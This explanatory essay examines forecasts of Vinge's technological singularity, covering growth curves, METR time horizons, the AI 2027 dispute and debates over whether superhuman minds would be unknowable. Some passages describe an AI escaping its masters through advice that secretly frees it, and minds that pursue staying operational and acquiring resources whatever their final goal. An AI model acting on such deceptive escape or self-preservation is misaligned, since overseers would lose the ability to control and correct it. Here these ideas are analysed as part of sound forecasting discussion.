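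Suppose someone times the first doubling at exactly ten years and the second at eight and a half, give or take six months. The ratio then lies between 0.8 and 0.9, which puts the end date 50 to 100 years after the start. If the error could be as large as a year and a half, the ratio could be 1, and there may be no end date. Timing later doublings would narrow the range, but with a ratio of 0.8, the first five doublings take 34 of the 50 years.

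Errors do less damage when growth is exponential than when the doubling time itself shrinks. In exponential growth, a starting level that is wrong by a factor of two shifts every later date by one doubling time, and a doubling time that is 10 percent too long makes every wait 10 percent too long. When each doubling time is a fixed ratio of the one before, an error in that ratio compounds with every doubling.

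### Three curves through the same early points

A forecaster also has to choose between exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth. Early on, all three have nearly the same percentage growth rate, because the quantity has not risen much and is still far below any ceiling. The curves in this table start at 1 and initially grow by 10 percent a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 50, and the hyperbola becomes infinite after 50 years.

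| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 27 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 50 | 39 | 148 | Infinite |

After five years, the exponential, the hyperbola and the S-curve are within about 3 percent of one another. By year 20 the hyperbola is clearly distinct, but the S-curve is still only 8 percent below the exponential. The S-curve does not reach half its ceiling until year 38, and a higher ceiling would take longer to detect.

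A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a curve will continue. Von Foerster's population formula also fitted its data closely before it failed. To choose between the curves, a forecaster needs to know what drives the growth and what could stop it. Alexander Chislenko made this point in the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Everyone can see that this forecast is wrong only because they know how children grow.

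### Whichever quantity is about to peak

Chislenko illustrated his warning about quantities that are about to peak by describing how people had moved from one trend to the next. They first watched population. When its growth slowed, they plotted energy use, then looked to expansion into space, and then to the memory and speed of computers. Each time, he wrote, all of history looked like a preparation for the explosion of that one quantity, and people forgot that they had recently been just as excited about another.

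A trend usually becomes famous after a long run of rapid growth, and this biases forecasts that extend it. The fastest-growing of many quantities is likely to have been lucky or to be on the steep middle part of an S-curve, and in both cases its growth is likely to slow.

Vinge replied that if superhuman intelligence never came, people would find other things to be enthusiastic about while progress stayed within narrower limits. He had explored that outcome in stories set in the "Slow Zone", a region where technology stops advancing after a few hundred years and people remember our time as the "era of failed dreams".

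Vinge singles out hardware because of its link with superhuman intelligence. That link is a reason to care about hardware, but not to expect its growth to last. For Vinge's purposes, the growth only has to last until someone builds a superhuman mind, so a forecaster needs to know how close today's machines are to one as well as how fast they are improving.

### METR's time horizons

AI researchers have changed measures much faster than Chislenko's forecasters did. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon score almost full marks on any new test. Someone then writes a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones, so there is no long trend to extend.

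METR tried to solve this problem with its time horizon, which rates every task by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a second to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though possibly faster in 2024. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons were about a fifth as long.

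If the long-run trend of doubling every seven months had continued from March 2025, the horizon would have reached about six hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is five doublings, or one every four months. Extending the long-run trend therefore gave a horizon less than a quarter of the longest one reported.

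The starting point also matters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster chose a median of 24. The next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out only two and a half months after its predecessor and scored about 12 hours, so the forecast already looked too low. But November's 27 hours is close to the forecast, if the new tasks are comparable with the old ones.

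That is uncertain, because METR had changed the tasks twice. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 on both the old and new tasks, but METR had not retested the earliest models, so both trends relied partly on the same old estimates. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks, a tenfold increase per year, and 89 days on the new ones, a 17-fold increase. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that even the larger set was nearly too easy, and the November update added much longer tasks. The update's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, but it comes from different tasks and newer models, so the increase from 89 days is not evidence of a slowdown.

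When a model can do nearly every task in a test, its estimated time horizon depends on a few of the longest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of machine-learning problems, estimates about 38 hours for the same model and reports that horizons double every 4.8 months.

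The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people, including tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon shrinks by that factor and the slope of the trend stays the same. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only four or five months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too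 short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

METR's tasks also favour work with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

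Horizons are far shorter in everyday research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from inside two AI companies to estimate the longest tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. These were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google, or 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's chart. If Naam's horizon and the METR-based one both doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, so the delay would keep growing.

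OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are more encouraging. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October. By October they also succeeded at 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long. At that lower standard of reliability, the horizon had more than doubled in seven months. Reliability on short tasks and occasional success on long ones are different trends, and METR's original chart does not show which matters more for speeding up research.

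Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying AI improves exponentially requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature, and nobody has such a scale for ability. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours grow exponentially when measured in hours, but form a straight line if each doubling counts as one step. The choice of scale does not change the date on which a model first completes a day-long task, but it does affect extrapolation, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, and extending a straight line on each gives a different date.

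### A step or an acceleration?

The trend has been faster since 2024, but faster growth can reflect a one-time step or a continuing acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that the evidence for a faster trend initially consisted of six data points and that later models confirmed it. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly at first because they had spent so little, so the post expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing. As of November 2026, the doubling time is 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase per year.

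METR's separate investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, raised the same question about a different measure. It concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone show one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration appears when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

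### The dispute over AI 2027

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's horizons at an 80 percent success rate, starting from 15 minutes in 2025. It assigned a probability of about 40 percent to exponential growth and about 40 percent to a faster curve, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last.

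This is the doubling-ratio example with a ratio of 0.9, so all the doublings are over after 45 months. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this date does not depend on how capable AI is at the start. One of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of work, which is about ten doublings above 15 minutes. On the faster curve, these take 29 months. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only 15 months, because the last doublings take almost no time. When a Reddit user set the model's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median was 2035.

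The forecasters had given several reasons for the faster curve. One was that horizons had recently doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven. titotal replied that many other curves fit a recent speed-up equally well. The forecasters also thought that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones, because the longer tasks require few additional skills. titotal doubted that long tasks get easier for AI, since there are fewer worked examples to learn from. The forecasters had also argued that companies now release new models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make past progress look faster than it was, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to drop the argument.

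Every curve in the model also included a speed-up from AI's help with research, so even the "exponential" one accelerated. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that AI research was already 66 percent faster than in 2022. One forecaster's own estimate of the benefit was 3 to 30 percent.

To show how little the data settled, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend by arguing that certain points should not count. Their dates for a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to 2035, and one curve levelled off before reaching that level. The forecasters' preferred version of the model had a similar problem. It began with an S-curve for scores on a set of AI research problems, and they had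 to guess its ceiling. They set it at 2.0 and reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. All of these are above 1.5, their estimate for the best human, so AI was bound to pass the best human in every version, whereas with a ceiling of 1.4 it never would have.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them, but did not think his criticisms overturned their main conclusion about superhuman coders. They defended publishing the least bad model they could build, saying it showed where their dates came from and gave others something to improve. *The practical value of flawed models* took a similar view while accepting much of the critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traced much of the disagreement to different views of how closely a forecast should match past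 data.

The next year's results partly test the disputed curve. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, in early 2026, at four hours, which is four doublings from 15 minutes in little more than a year. On the disputed curve, they would have taken fifteen and a half months, and on the exponential one 18, so even the faster curve was slightly too slow on METR's tasks. This does not confirm the disputed curve's shape, because one of titotal's six curves assumed that the recent doubling time of about three and a half months would continue, and it fits the result as well. His objection to the later part of the disputed curve also stands, because measuring a four-hour horizon cannot justify predicting an infinite one.

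Meanwhile, the forecasts moved back and forth. In mid-2025, Lifland allowed for uncertainty in the 10 percent figure and made other changes, and his median for a superhuman coder in the preferred version moved about two years later, to 2030. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi links a new round of revisions to METR's investigation at Anthropic. He puts the chance of AI being able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and warns that slight differences in acceleration can move such dates a long way.

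### Popper's argument

All these forecasts concern how fast people or machines will make discoveries. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict what the discoveries will be. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, but "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could fully describe next century's physics today would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can use scientific methods to predict how knowledge will grow, or the part of history that depends on it.

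Popper's argument is strong against predictions of what will be discovered, but a forecast of how fast discoveries will come need not include the discoveries themselves. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades, and people who extended the trend were right without knowing how engineers would do it. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

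But content can affect the rate. If progress in a field comes from a hundred small, independent advances a year, chance typically changes the total by about 10 percent, so the pace is fairly predictable. With only four large advances a year, chance typically changes the total by half. A discovery can also change how people make discoveries. If a new way of training models caused the speed-up in METR's chart after 2024, someone extending the earlier trend would have had to foresee that method, or at least its effect, to predict the speed-up. Vinge's Singularity is an extreme case, because the invention that would change the pace is a new kind of intelligence that could itself invent.

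New fields cause the same difficulty. Second Thoughts gives the example of someone who studied AI's speech-recognition scores in 2013. That person could have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have learned from them that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Popper's argument therefore allows forecasts of the pace of a known kind of progress, as long as its methods stay much the same. But it is a serious obstacle to forecasting which kinds of progress will matter, which is what most people want to know about the future.

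### Plans that cover more change

Even a perfectly known trend becomes harder to plan for as it speeds up. If a technology's capability doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^(P/D) during a plan of P years. If the time horizons of AI systems double every seven months, they grow by a factor of about 11 during a two-year project. If they double every 3.6 months, the factor is about 100. To keep the amount of change within a plan constant, planners have to shorten the plan in proportion to the doubling time.

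When the pace of change keeps rising, plans of the same length cover more and more change. In the example where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, a ten-year plan made at the start covers one doubling. A plan made in year 20 covers a 3.5-fold increase, and one made in year 30 covers almost a ninefold increase. A plan made in year 40 runs up to the date when the equation fails.

In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book on long-term thinking, Stewart Brand thought that the prospect of a singularity was already shortening people's horizons. He wrote that they had begun to speak of the near future in months instead of years and the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries, to treat anything decades away as unknowable, and to see haste as a virtue. Brand offered no measurements, and people who worked with computers in the 1990s were not typical. The effect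 he described could occur even if the forecast is wrong, since people who expect an upheaval in five years have little reason to plan for twenty.

A shorter planning horizon makes sense only for plans that depend on the fast-moving technology. A city may be unable to plan its software two years ahead, but it still has to decide how high to build a flood wall that will stand for a century, and faster computers do not change how high the river rises. AI could change how much the wall costs to build or who lives behind it.

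For plans that do depend on AI, titotal and thezvi give similar advice, although they disagree about what is likely. titotal recommends plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI's development. thezvi thinks a plan is no good unless it would work both with a fast transition in 2027 and with a later one.

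## Would a world with superhuman minds be unknowable?

Vinge thought forecasters could not describe the world after machines became more intelligent than people, even if they knew every growth curve and the date of the change exactly. In his view, a lesser mind cannot model a greater one. Better data on growth cannot settle this claim, since it is about what minds can understand.

### The wall and the goldfish

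In 1993 Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", a difficulty he had described in his *Omni* column ten years earlier. In the 1995 interview that Kelly (2010) republished as *Singular Visionary*, he called everything past the Singularity completely unknowable. He also compared people after the Singularity to goldfish, "permanently clueless" about the human world around them.

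Vinge told Wired (2012) that someone could explain our world to Mark Twain but not to a goldfish. Twain, who died in 1910, did not foresee the internet, but he could have followed an account of it. A goldfish lacks the ability to understand as well as the information. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 post on the mailing list that later debated Vinge's idea, notes that people in 1798 could not predict 1898 and that science fiction writers expect their projections to be wrong. Vinge worried instead that these writers might be unable to imagine any possibilities at all.

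The strong version of the claim is that people could not predict the new world, imagine it or even follow an explanation of it. The mild version, which Vinge defended in 1998, is that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Under the mild version, people might still understand a good deal.

### More speed or a different kind of mind

How much people could understand of a superhuman mind depends on how it differs from their own. Weak superhumanity is human thought run faster. Vinge introduced it by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that over some years of their own time, the captives would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

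A mind that runs a million times faster does a year's thinking in 32 seconds and about 2,700 years' thinking in a day. In the mailing-list discussion with Finney and colleagues, Vinge said that speeding up uploads (human minds copied onto computers) would produce only this weak kind of superhumanity. The uploads would seem superhuman to outsiders but would not become much greater in themselves.

An ordinary person with enough time could understand any single thing such a mind did. But someone who needs a year to follow what the mind experiences as a year's work would fall another 2,700 years behind every day. Weak superhumanity could therefore make the world impossible to keep up with, even though people could understand any part of it.

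A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, not just in speed. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind, which would gain no human insight however fast it ran, though he added that a cleverly rewired one might do better. On this view, running a mind faster only brings the same thoughts sooner, because its structure determines which thoughts it can have. The example clarifies the distinction but does not show that any mental structure could surpass ours by as much as ours surpasses a dog's.

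Vinge did try to describe what a world with superhuman minds might be like. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil would fit them badly, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. He saw a similar difficulty with immortality. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had been.

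In a short 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies in the 1998 discussion, Vinge compared superhuman minds to bacteria and companies. Very different types of bacteria pass genes to one another, so the losers in a competition often contribute to later solutions. Companies combine and break up, and a failed company's knowledge can survive it. Superhuman minds might compete similarly, joining to work on a hard problem and then splitting into smaller minds, perhaps some of human size.

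Readers can infer from this description, for instance, that defeat need not mean death, even though they don't learn what it would feel like to be such a mind. Bostrom holds that people cannot form a realistic intuitive idea of what a radically enhanced human would think and care about. People could still know a lot about such beings, much as someone blind from birth can learn optics. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the best guesses about the new world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, which suggests he thought some guesses could be useful.

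### Hanson's fog

Before 1998, the people Vinge talked to mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. In the discussion that Hanson organised, participants most often challenged Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Hanson himself rejected the idea that minds stand on a single ladder, each baffled by those well above it. Animals have impressive specific skills but can hardly form or communicate abstract ideas, while humans acquired general language, which lets them express a very wide range of claims. In Hanson's view, goldfish fail to understand us because they lack any abstract comprehension, which people already have. He thought that people could understand the general nature of many kinds of mind more capable than theirs. If the best account of some new mind required new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain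 them to us. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

The theory of computation offers some support for such a threshold. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, argued that people can do this too, so a greater mind would differ from ours as a newer computer differs from an older one with less memory. Vinge needed a difference more like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no evidence that anything exceeds us in that way.

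But a person can carry out a program without understanding it. With enough paper and time, someone could work through any program by hand. A trillion steps at one per second would take about 32,000 years, and at the end the person might still not know what the program was for. Hanson's examples have the same weakness. He wrote that even some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything that people explained to them in enough detail, which is true only if "understand" means little more than following instructions.

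Hanson is more convincing when he limits himself to general understanding. People know that a chess program works by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, even though nobody can follow the millions of positions it examines. He also pointed out that groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member, so humanity isn't limited to what a single brain can understand.

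It is hard to investigate whether there is a second threshold above language. If someone could state an idea beyond human comprehension, people would already understand part of it. Vinge therefore could not have given a convincing example even if he was right, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against him. The step from goldfish to humans shows that one threshold exists, but this is weak evidence for another.

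### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still considered the mild version very credible. He also still intuitively favoured the strong one, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

He then suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious. People recognise a friend's face without knowing how they do it, and ideas often seem to come from nowhere. Vinge described a superhuman creature of this kind as much like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition". It would coordinate vast amounts of information unconsciously, and a conscious part of roughly human depth might use the results to make decisions.

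Sullivan thought large companies already worked this way. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a chief executive of ordinary intelligence makes decisions based on an enormous amount of other people's thinking.

If Vinge's suggestion is right, people could probably hold a conversation with such a mind, which nobody can do with a goldfish. They might still learn little from it about how it reached its conclusions, just as a friend can't usefully explain how she recognised a face because she isn't aware of the process. The whole mind could still be far more creative and competent than a person, and its conscious part might find its own best ideas as mysterious as we do.

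After reading these replies, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he moved the dispute to timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of improving technology could lead to a world we can hardly envision, but Vinge expected such a world within decades. Nine days later, in the debate among Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

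That is slightly unfair, since the mild version does make a comparison with past progress. But it is credible partly because it is such a weak claim, and Vinge never said how to measure whether one kind of progress was less understandable than another.

He also kept using the stronger language. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he used the goldfish comparison again and said he leaned towards the event-horizon view more than most people. He told *Reason* that events after the Singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". His 1998 concession was about what he could defend in argument, and his intuition seems to have changed much less.

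### Limits that bind any mind

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, thought Vinge's standard for calling something predictable was too strict. A forecast is useful if it gives some futures a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. Forecasts about a world of superhuman machines might be much less reliable and still rule out some possibilities.

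Physics provides the clearest limits on what superhuman minds could do. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, and there is no evidence that either is possible. Further limits can be discovered by reasoning from facts already known. In 1982, physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device, even one built by a superhuman engineer, can copy an unknown quantum state.

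Computation has limits too. In Nielsen's example, Succinct Circuit Value, a computer is given a short description of a possibly huge circuit of logic gates and must work out the circuit's output. A description one digit longer can specify a circuit twice as large. Mathematicians have proved that no conventional algorithm can solve the problem efficiently in every case. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, but in 1998 no proof covered them. If each additional binary digit doubles the time required, a computer a million times faster can handle descriptions only about 20 digits longer, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

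Vinge recalled suggesting, perhaps through a fictional character, that superhuman minds could reach any goal that humans could state and objectively check. But he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that such minds could not reach.

However, these limits rule out few of the possibilities people care about. Knowing that a superhuman mind will never travel faster than light does not help predict whether it will govern cities, ignore them or demolish them. Nielsen granted that such constraints were perhaps not the interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics and economies, which are already hard to forecast.

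He was also optimistic because superhuman minds might not take over human affairs. Richard Feynman, a great physicist, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant form of life because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superhuman machines occupied a niche that people don't use, human life might stay as predictable as before. Vinge found this plausible and imagined such minds preferring the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that less capable superhumans might still have to stay on Earth with us.

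### What insects know about people

Hal Finney started from the comparison with lower animals that made people pessimistic. Insects cannot understand humans, but they probably cannot understand anything, so he looked instead at the working model of the world contained in their instincts. A butterfly finds flowers, rests when it needs to and avoids large animals, including people. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so its model of humans is accurate in the way that matters to its survival. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for thousands of years using equally crude models. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the thoughts behind it.

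The argument shows that some useful predictions are possible despite a large gap in intelligence, but Finney chose insects that do well around people. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the dunes of San Francisco, died out in the 1940s after the city had spread over most of its habitat. An instinct to fly away from large animals gives a butterfly some protection against a collector with a net, but it doesn't help when houses are built over its habitat. Insects also acquired their models through natural selection, which took countless generations of wrong guesses. People would have to get theirs by reasoning or by surviving their early mistakes.

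Insects do best where human behaviour is regular, and they can exploit it without knowing that humans are responsible. In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge raised the possibility that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and would take it for another force of nature. People might still be able to predict its regular behaviour, as fishermen predict the tides from a table, but those predictions could fail if it began to respond to what people did.

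### Forecasting from goals

Bostrom proposed forecasting the future from what superhuman minds would want. People will create these minds, or become them, and so can influence their values. With very advanced technology, the minds could reshape the world to match those values. So a forecaster should work out which values the creators are likely to hold and ask what a world that fulfils them would contain. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because each set of values would lead history along its own track to a different end state.

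He did not assume that great intelligence brings noble aims. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, though he could not think why anyone would build one. He also admitted that people might know a superintelligence's goal and still be unable to predict much of the result. For example, if its goal were to maximize pleasure in the universe, people might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would achieve that.

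One of Bostrom's forecasts was that superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He disagreed with Vinge's suggestion that the universe looks empty because advanced civilisations elsewhere are too strange for us to interact with. Vinge, answering another commentator, the novelist David Brin, wrote that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the Singularity does. Astronomers have seen no sign of a superintelligence spreading through space, but that may only mean that there are no other civilisations.

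Yudkowsky took the opposite view in 1998, arguing that human expectations about the future rest on evolution, large-scale physics and the strategies of mortal beings, and that none of these would survive superintelligence. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

In essays he wrote ten years later, he distinguished between predicting what someone will do and predicting the outcome. If you could always predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, you could play that move yourself and would be as strong as he is. A weaker player therefore cannot know all of a stronger player's moves in advance, but can be almost certain who will win.

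Suppose you are playing chess against Kasparov and give his three possible moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and that over many positions such estimates prove accurate. Now replace him with a machine that picks each move at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts of individual moves would be just as accurate. Yet you would expect to lose to Kasparov and beat the machine, because he chooses moves that suit the position and the machine does not. The belief that he is a better player is therefore a belief about the outcome of the game.

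Chess ratings put this kind of forecast into numbers. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. A lead of 400 points gives 91 percent and a lead of 800 gives 99 percent. Someone who has never learned the rules of chess can make this forecast.

The same reasoning lets us predict real-world outcomes, for example that a far more capable mind will get the resources it seeks or win a conflict it enters. But it gives almost no information about the methods, timing or side effects, which could matter most to everyone else, as the Xerces blue's fate suggests.

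Even predicting that a superior mind will win requires knowing that its goal is attainable. No intelligence can beat a child who has learned to play noughts and crosses correctly, so Nielsen's limits are of some use here after all. Forecasters also need evidence that the mind is superior at the activity in question. Chess players earn ratings over many games, but a new kind of mind would have no record of running an economy or fighting a war.

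Above all, forecasters have to know the goal. Chess players normally want to win, and the forecast about Kasparov depends mainly on this. If he had secretly decided to lose, his skill would make defeat more certain. Bostrom's argument meets this condition only if the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intended, and he set aside cases where they make a serious mistake. Companies now shape their AI models' behaviour through training, but they have no reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

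One partial way round the problem is to predict a mind's intermediate aims instead of its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that some intermediate aims serve almost any final goal. A mind that wants park benches and a mind that wants mathematical proofs both do better if they keep running and acquire materials and energy. If they are right, people could forecast competition for resources while knowing little about what the resources were for. The forecast would fail for a mind whose goal took few resources to fulfil, so people would still need to know roughly what sort of goal the mind has.

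### When "unknowable" ends the discussion

Anders Sandberg complained that many conversations stopped as soon as someone said nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity. He compared this with religious believers who end an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God", and thought it made people feel helpless. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's admirers regularly scolded others for even attempting an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

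Bostrom pointed out that if knowledge of that world is impossible to obtain, nobody can tell whether a present action would make it better or worse, so there is no reason to try to influence how it arrives. This does not refute the strong claim, since a discouraging belief can be true, but it shows how much the claim would have to establish. A precaution that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent may be well worth taking, however little anyone can say about the details. The strong version has to rule out knowledge of even that one-point improvement, while the mild version does not.

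Vinge neither issued the rebuke nor defended the silence. He said he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to do so. It is less clear why he limited the second claim to soft takeoffs, since people in a hard takeoff would have no time to learn from what they saw and would have to rely on what they had already worked out.

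## How have Vinge's date and warning signs held up?

Vinge (2010) told a conference on applications of AI that nobody knew any more than before about what would follow the Singularity, but that the run-up to it "should be a more tractable question". By then he had repeated his predicted date several times and had told audiences what signs to look for beforehand.

### The window from 2005 to 2030

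In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" gets a new deadline each time someone repeats it. But in his abstract, Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a deadline that passed in 2023.

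Vinge's date came mainly from the hardware trend. At a 1992 workshop he cited, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap takes 20 years and closing the second takes 66, so the same trend could put the date at 2012 or 2058.

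Vinge expected good software to take longer than hardware. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report on the singularity, the science writer John Horgan put the brain's processing power at roughly 10 quadrillion operations per second. A Japanese supercomputer passed that figure in 2011 and no superhuman mind followed, so matching the brain's estimated power was a poor guide to when one would arrive.

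Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century was wrong. Vinge was right not to expect greater-than-human intelligence before 2005, but he also expected it by the end of 2030, and that part of his forecast is still open.

The event has not happened yet by either man's definition. Good required a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and in 2007 Vinge also wrote of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI models have recently proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group sets for its employees.

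The years that have passed without the event count somewhat against the forecast. Suppose someone in 1993 had given a 90 percent chance to the event happening within Vinge's window, spread evenly over its 26 years, and 10 percent to later or never. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the four remaining years hold about 14 of the 90 points, and later or never still holds 10. The chance of the event arriving by 2030 is then 14 out of 24, or about 58 percent. Vinge gave no percentages, and this calculation ignores everything people have learned about AI since 1993, much of which makes an early date more likely.

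Vinge did not change the window himself. In his 2008 essay for the special report, he stood by 2030, assuming no catastrophe. When friends asked in 2010 whether the Singularity was on schedule, he said it was. In the same 2008 report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030. Brooks also expected a gradual period of change instead of a single event.

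### Scenarios in place of extrapolation

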